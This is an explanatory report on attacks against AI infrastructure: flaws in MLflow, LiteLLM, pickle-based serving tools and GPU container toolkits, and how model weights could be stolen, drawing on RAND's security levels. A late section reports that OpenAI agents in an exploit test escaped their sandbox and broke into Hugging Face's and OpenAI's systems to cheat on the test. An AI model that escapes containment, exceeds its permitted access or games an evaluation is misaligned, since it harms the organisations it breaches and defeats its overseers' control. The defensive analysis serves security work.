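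MLflow, which developers use to record experiments and manage finished models, had a flaw of the kind that Dong and colleagues found in seven projects. MLflow can send a webhook, an automatic message to another web address, when a model changes. It has a function for testing the address and seeing the reply, which by default anyone could use without logging in.

MLflow had a check that was meant to block internal addresses, but according to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, it covered only the first address. MLflow then followed any redirect without checking the new address. An attacker could supply a harmless-looking address that redirected to the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a rented machine its temporary credentials. Outsiders cannot normally reach this service, but MLflow would contact it and return the response to the attacker.

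The CVE appeared on 17 August 2026 with a score of 9.3. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites the security firm WatchTowr, which said attacks began within hours and that the attackers were extracting cloud credentials. CISA listed the flaw two days later. MLflow 3.15.0 fixes it, but an operator whose credentials leaked before the upgrade also has to replace them.

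Another MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-4035, could leak credentials from the server. It has a severity score of 9.1, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4035* lists no known attacks. MLflow fixed it in version 3.11.0.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer described six flaws in ClearML, which does a similar job to MLflow. The file server had no login, so anyone who could reach it could read, change or delete what it stored. ClearML's Python library also loaded some saved results with pickle, so an attacker who uploaded a malicious result could run code on the computer of a data scientist who later opened it, even if that computer was not exposed to the internet. HiddenLayer demonstrated these flaws but did not report any attacks that used them.

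### LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM can run as a gateway, a server through which an organisation sends all its requests to AI companies. The gateway holds access keys and can often reach a database and cloud services. An intruder can steal its credentials without tampering with the LiteLLM package.

Microsoft (2026) reported a confirmed attack on LiteLLM in August. The attackers probably got in by combining two flaws. The first, CVE-2026-42271, is in a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use such tools. If the tool is on the same machine, LiteLLM starts whatever program the request names. The feature required a login, but the second flaw, in a web framework LiteLLM uses called Starlette, could let an outsider skip it.

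Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's settings to collect AI companies' access keys, LiteLLM's master key and the address and password of its database. They used the password to copy more keys from the database. They also installed a disguised miner, deleted other miners' scheduled tasks and added a login key of their own so they could return. Brandefense, a security company, says that LiteLLM fixed the first flaw in version 1.83.7 and that CISA listed it as exploited on 8 June 2026.

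Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot, an imitation LiteLLM server, recorded attempts to abuse the same testing feature. Three addresses sent it 601 requests, each carrying a program that searched for about 80 named secrets as well as cloud credentials. A second version, which appeared three days after the first, could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes. The program was designed to return what it found inside the server's ordinary reply, disguised as a tool description, so a defender watching only for unexpected outgoing connections would miss it. The honeypot did not run the program, so these were only attempted thefts.

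In *Off Guard*, a study for Wiz, Shriki (2026) found that 9.6 percent of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet accepted the default master key or required no login. An attacker could have entered these servers, about 295 in all, without exploiting a flaw.

Wiz also found a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, in how LiteLLM controlled access to MCP tools. LiteLLM let requests through with tokens it did not recognise, in case they belonged to an outside service such as GitHub, so any made-up token worked. An intruder could then use whatever tools the organisation had made available to everyone, which might include a database or a file store. Attackers exploited the flaw on Wiz's honeypots, and CISA has listed it.

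Shriki demonstrated a more powerful attack but did not report that anyone had used it. LiteLLM lets administrators submit Python code that screens requests, and the server ran this code with full administrator rights. The attack required administrator access, which anyone could get on a gateway that used the default key. LiteLLM has released patches for both flaws.

Attackers do not always use a gateway's special position. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security company Darktrace found someone mining cryptocurrency on an Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy". The machine had permission to use Amazon's hosted AI models, but Darktrace described the abuse as ordinary mining.

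In one of Microsoft's two other cases, attackers broke into RAGFlow, which helps models answer questions from an organisation's documents. They changed its startup code so that it copied each new access key as a user entered it. If an organisation had replaced its stolen keys without cleaning the server, the attackers would have obtained the new ones too. They installed no miner, and Microsoft could not identify the flaw they used.

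Kestra runs automated workflows and, like Ray, is built to carry out tasks that users submit. Microsoft thinks the attackers bypassed Kestra's login through CVE-2026-49869 and submitted a malicious workflow. Kestra's container had access to the control interface of Docker, the software that manages containers, and the attackers used that access to read other containers' secrets. Then they installed a miner.

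### Pickled messages between machines

When a model runs on several machines, the machines exchange messages. Many serving programs handle this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately loads it with pickle, which is dangerous if the program accepts messages from anyone.

Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications with Llama models, had this flaw (CVE-2024-50050). Meta fixed it in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that carries data without function calls. BeyondMachines notes that the developers of ZeroMQ's Python library also added a warning about using the function with untrusted data.

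Oligo Security then found the same pattern in other serving programs and named it ShadowMQ in November 2025. According to Cyberwarzone, the unsafe logic had been copied from project to project. One file in SGLang, a widely used serving program, was marked as adapted from vLLM, another serving program. Modular had copied the same logic from both into its Max Server. Copying working code is normal in open-source software, but when the original project fixes a flaw, the copies stay vulnerable until their own maintainers notice and fix it.

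Rescana's *ShadowMQ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports more than 30 critical flaws, but that figure includes flaws in AI coding tools, so it overstates the size of this group. Oligo found and reported the flaws below but did not describe attacks that used them.

| Program | Flaw | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed |
| vLLM's older engine | CVE-2025-30165 | Not fixed; newer engine unaffected |
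| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed |
| SGLang | No CVE listed | Incomplete fix |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE listed | Not fixed |

According to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, vLLM's developers decided not to fix the flaw because doing so would have required extensive changes to an engine that was already off by default. They advised anyone still using the engine to keep it on a secure network. The danger was also narrower than in Llama Stack because the flaw is in the secondary machines, which load messages from the primary one. An attacker would generally need to control the primary machine first.

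Another vLLM flaw was easier to reach because vLLM accepted pickled messages on every network interface when operators combined it with Mooncake, a system for moving data between serving machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. The developers fixed it in version 0.8.5.

Even after the publicity about ShadowMQ, CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (April 2026) described the same combination of an open ZeroMQ connection and pickle in KTransformers, which speeds up large models.

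LMDeploy, another serving program, had a similar flaw. An attacker could send a web request that made LMDeploy connect to a machine the attacker controlled, which then replied with a malicious pickle. Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) shows that LMDeploy checked the reply's type only after loading the pickle, when the malicious code had already run. The flaw affects only systems that split the work of answering a request between machines. Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* says that version 0.16.0 fixes the flaw and that code demonstrating the attack is public.

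In October 2026, reports described a critical flaw in LMCache that let attackers run code remotely without authenticating. LMCache stores a model's intermediate calculations so that servers do not have to repeat them. The first reports, including The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), said there was no fix. By 16 October, version 0.5.6 had fixed the flaw, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026).

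By default, LMCache accepts messages only from the same machine, which is safe from outside attack. But the affected feature exists to share stored calculations, and operators who wanted to share them across machines often opened the connection to the network. The official containers also ran LMCache with full administrator rights. The new version replaces pickle with a format that accepts only a fixed list of data types, and its containers no longer run as administrator. It also changes the message format, so operators may have to upgrade every machine in a cluster together.

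## Can attackers reach private models and their weights?

Customers of a hosted AI service usually share its machines, so the service has to run each customer's code while keeping it away from the others' data. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz have bypassed that separation several times. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI services are especially prone to such flaws because running a customer's model amounts to running any code the customer supplies.

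### From an uploaded model to other tenants

Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try models on the company's machines. In 2024, Wiz tested how well it isolated customers from one another. The researchers copied GPT-2, a small open model, changed its pickle file so that loading it would open a reverse shell, and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent the model a query, Hugging Face loaded the file, and the shell gave them control of the container it ran in. Hugging Face ran pickle files even when its scanner had flagged them, because many users still relied on the format.

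The container was part of a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. From inside it, the researchers could contact the kind of metadata service that attackers later reached through MLflow. The service returned the credentials of the machine hosting their container, which they used to list what was running in the cluster and read secrets stored there. Wiz says an attacker could have gone on to reach other customers' models, but its account does not describe the researchers opening any.

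The researchers found another weakness in Spaces. Running applications were well isolated, but Hugging Face built each one from the customer's instructions, and code that ran during the build could reach an internal store of container images. Many customers shared the store, and any of them could overwrite its contents, so an intruder could have replaced other customers' applications with altered copies. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix both problems and began using Wiz's commercial scanning tools.

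At Replicate, a similar service, the researchers could not easily break out of their container. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that they instead attacked a neighbouring container's network connection. The connection led to a queue of many customers' requests and was unencrypted, so they could insert their own commands. They targeted a request from another of their own accounts, read the prompt and showed that they could change the answer. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

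Wiz's researchers began their attack on SAP AI Core, a service for businesses, with an ordinary training job. Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers’ data* quotes Wiz as saying that they reached customers' private files and the credentials for their accounts on other clouds. The researchers also gained administrator rights over the cluster. SecurityWeek reports that SAP patched the five flaws on 15 May 2024.

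*Pickle in the Middle*, a report by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes how the group read a model's weights by exploiting a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving. By default, the software put each upload in a storage area whose name anyone could work out from the customer's project ID and region. If an attacker had already created a storage area with that name, the software used it without checking who owned it.

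The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service collected it. Unit 42's automated program replaced it in less than 1.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the malicious pickle ran and sent out the serving machine's credentials. In Unit 42's test environment, those credentials gave access to files from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights. Google finished fixing the flaw in April 2026.

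Unit 42's earlier study *ModeLeak* described a simpler attack on the same platform. If a company deployed a poisoned model from a public repository, that model could copy out the company's private models and their adapters, the small add-ons that hold the results of customising a large language model.

### One component, many clouds

Most of these flaws came from how one company had set up its service. A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit can affect many companies at once, because AI providers widely use this software to give containers access to NVIDIA GPUs.

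One such flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a timing error. When a container starts, the toolkit takes certain library files from the container image and attaches them elsewhere in the container's file system. It checked that all the paths stayed inside the container before attaching the files one by one, but attaching one file could change where the next path led. A malicious image could therefore include a path that passed the check but pointed to the host machine's files by the time the toolkit used it.

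The Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho used this flaw against two providers. At Replicate, the host's files contained the password to the shared request queue, so the researchers could again read and interfere with customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean, the files held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and those credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models.

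NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete. Researchers found a way around it, tracked as CVE-2025-23359, so providers that had installed the first patch needed a second one. The Hacker News (2025) reports severity scores of 9.0 for the original flaw and 8.3 for the bypass.

In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described another escape, CVE-2025-23266, which also scores 9.0. While preparing a container, the toolkit runs a helper program with high privileges on the host. The helper started inside the container's file system, where a malicious image could make it load a library the attacker had put there. The attacker's code then had full control of the host. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* notes that the exploit needed only three lines of build instructions, and that the flaw put private models on shared services at risk.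 CISA's assessment of 18 July 2025, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, lists no exploitation.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise providers not to rely on containers alone. A virtual machine adds a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system kernel.

### Data left in GPU memory

One tenant can also read another's data through a shared GPU without escaping its container. Trail of Bits showed this in January 2024 with a flaw it called LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). A GPU has small areas of fast memory for the numbers a program is working on. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left.

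On one AMD graphics card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. Answering one query with a 7-billion-weight model takes many such runs, which leaked about 181 megabytes in total, enough for the researchers to reconstruct the model's reply.

The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it in GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm, so it matters less for the many AI services that run on NVIDIA hardware. An attacker also had to be able to run code on the victim's GPU. In the demonstration, the researchers exposed a victim's private conversation with an open model. They used the model's published weights to work out its reply, so the demonstration did not expose a private model.

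### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Wiz, Unit 42 and Trail of Bits demonstrated what an attacker could do. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems without anyone's permission.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Working as many separate agents, they escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. Hugging Face concluded in its final account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

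According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. An agent then uploaded a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned some of their own files, which contained credentials for production systems. Another weakness in the same process let the agents run commands on the servers.

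The agents then did much as Wiz had done two years earlier, taking temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service and reading the cluster's secrets. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to administrator-level access in several clusters. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's private network.

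Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July. It found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. They also read operational records about customers' searches. OpenAI's first statement (2026) said the models had taken solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that network restrictions kept the models out of the main production database, and that they reached a separate internal database used for processing datasets.

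The agents also changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached a release. Hugging Face found its published packages and container images clean, and saw no evidence of tampering with public models. Neither company's final account mentions theft of model weights. This is limited reassurance, because the agents were looking for test answers, and an intruder looking for private models might have used the same access to try to take them.

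Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

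### A leak without an exploit

The best-known leak of a leading model's weights involved no hacking. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass it on to others.

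Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not undo the leak. A company can cancel a stolen password or access key on its own servers, but it cannot disable copied weights, because people can run them offline. They can also retrain the weights to remove safeguards.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out a plan for preventing the theft of model weights. It identifies about 38 ways to attack a developer and cites hundreds of real examples. The methods include running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, tampering with suppliers, physically breaking in, and bribing or coercing employees. In most cases, a single weakness can be enough for an attack to succeed. About a dozen of the methods are probably feasible only for states.

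The report defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. The resources below are RAND's rough illustrations of what such an attacker could use in one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
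| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Most of the known attacks on AI infrastructure seem to belong near the bottom of this scale. The attackers who took over Ray clusters and open notebooks searched the internet for servers without logins, so SL2 defences should be enough to stop them. The thefts of publishing tokens from Trivy and LiteLLM took more planning and fit the criminal groups at SL3. The LLaMA leak also belongs around SL3, because it came through people trusted with access. Wiz's escapes are harder to place. A small team carried them out, but finding a new flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit takes more skill than scanning for open servers.

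OpenAI's agents fit RAND's scale poorly because it measures attackers by people and money. The agents found previously unknown flaws, shared what they learned and worked in parallel for days. OpenAI concludes that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. If it doesn't, attackers with a small group's budget may soon be able to mount operations that RAND associated with a much larger group.

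Nevo and colleagues thought developers could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. They advised developers to keep all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and restrict the programs that use them so that nobody can extract the weights through those programs. Their other recommendations were to guard against insiders, build several layers of defence, and pay outside experts to attack the developer's systems. They also recommended confidential computing, which is harder to adopt and uses special hardware to protect data during processing. This could help even after a container escape, because control of the host would not automatically expose the weights.

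Stopping the strongest attackers would take further measures, such as physical limits on how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice. Researchers found in 2026 that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time to smuggle out a model from months to days.

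### What developers do

Leading developers have mostly set security targets below SL5. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard, with more than 100 controls that include limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for certain kinds of access. The standard is aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic does not claim that it would stop the most sophisticated states. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

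According to OpenAI's report on the July intrusion, by 23 July 2026 the company had moved the weights of one family of research models to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and begun changing the encryption keys. RAND had recommended keeping weights in a small number of controlled places two years earlier, and the clean-up suggests that OpenAI had not fully done so for these models.

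In the same incident, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment on 19 July and read 956 secrets from its cloud storage for credentials. The report mentions no theft of weights there either. OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections across its research clusters and now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines.

Outsiders examined parts of the incident, but they did not publish an audit of OpenAI's weight security. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, took part in an unpaid review with the evaluation group METR. Their review focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's planned repairs.

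In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. They suggested that developing and installing the defences needed for SL5 might take around five years, which would mean around 2029 even if developers had started at once. Some of these defences depended on hardware that did not yet exist, such as devices that answer queries without releasing the weights they hold.

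It would also disrupt developers' work. RAND's proposals include completely isolated networks for training and research, but researchers routinely download packages and data, and customers expect to reach models online. OpenAI said its emergency controls after the July intrusion came "at the cost of research velocity", and those controls fell well short of complete isolation. A developer that accepted such delays alone could fall behind less careful competitors. RAND does not argue that every model needs this protection, but it recommends starting early on those that might because of the long lead time.

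Nobody has publicly confirmed that attackers stole a frontier model's weights through an exploit like those used against Ray, serving tools or shared clouds. Oligo has warned that weights could be stolen from Ray clusters. A theft could have gone undetected, since copying weights leaves the originals in place.
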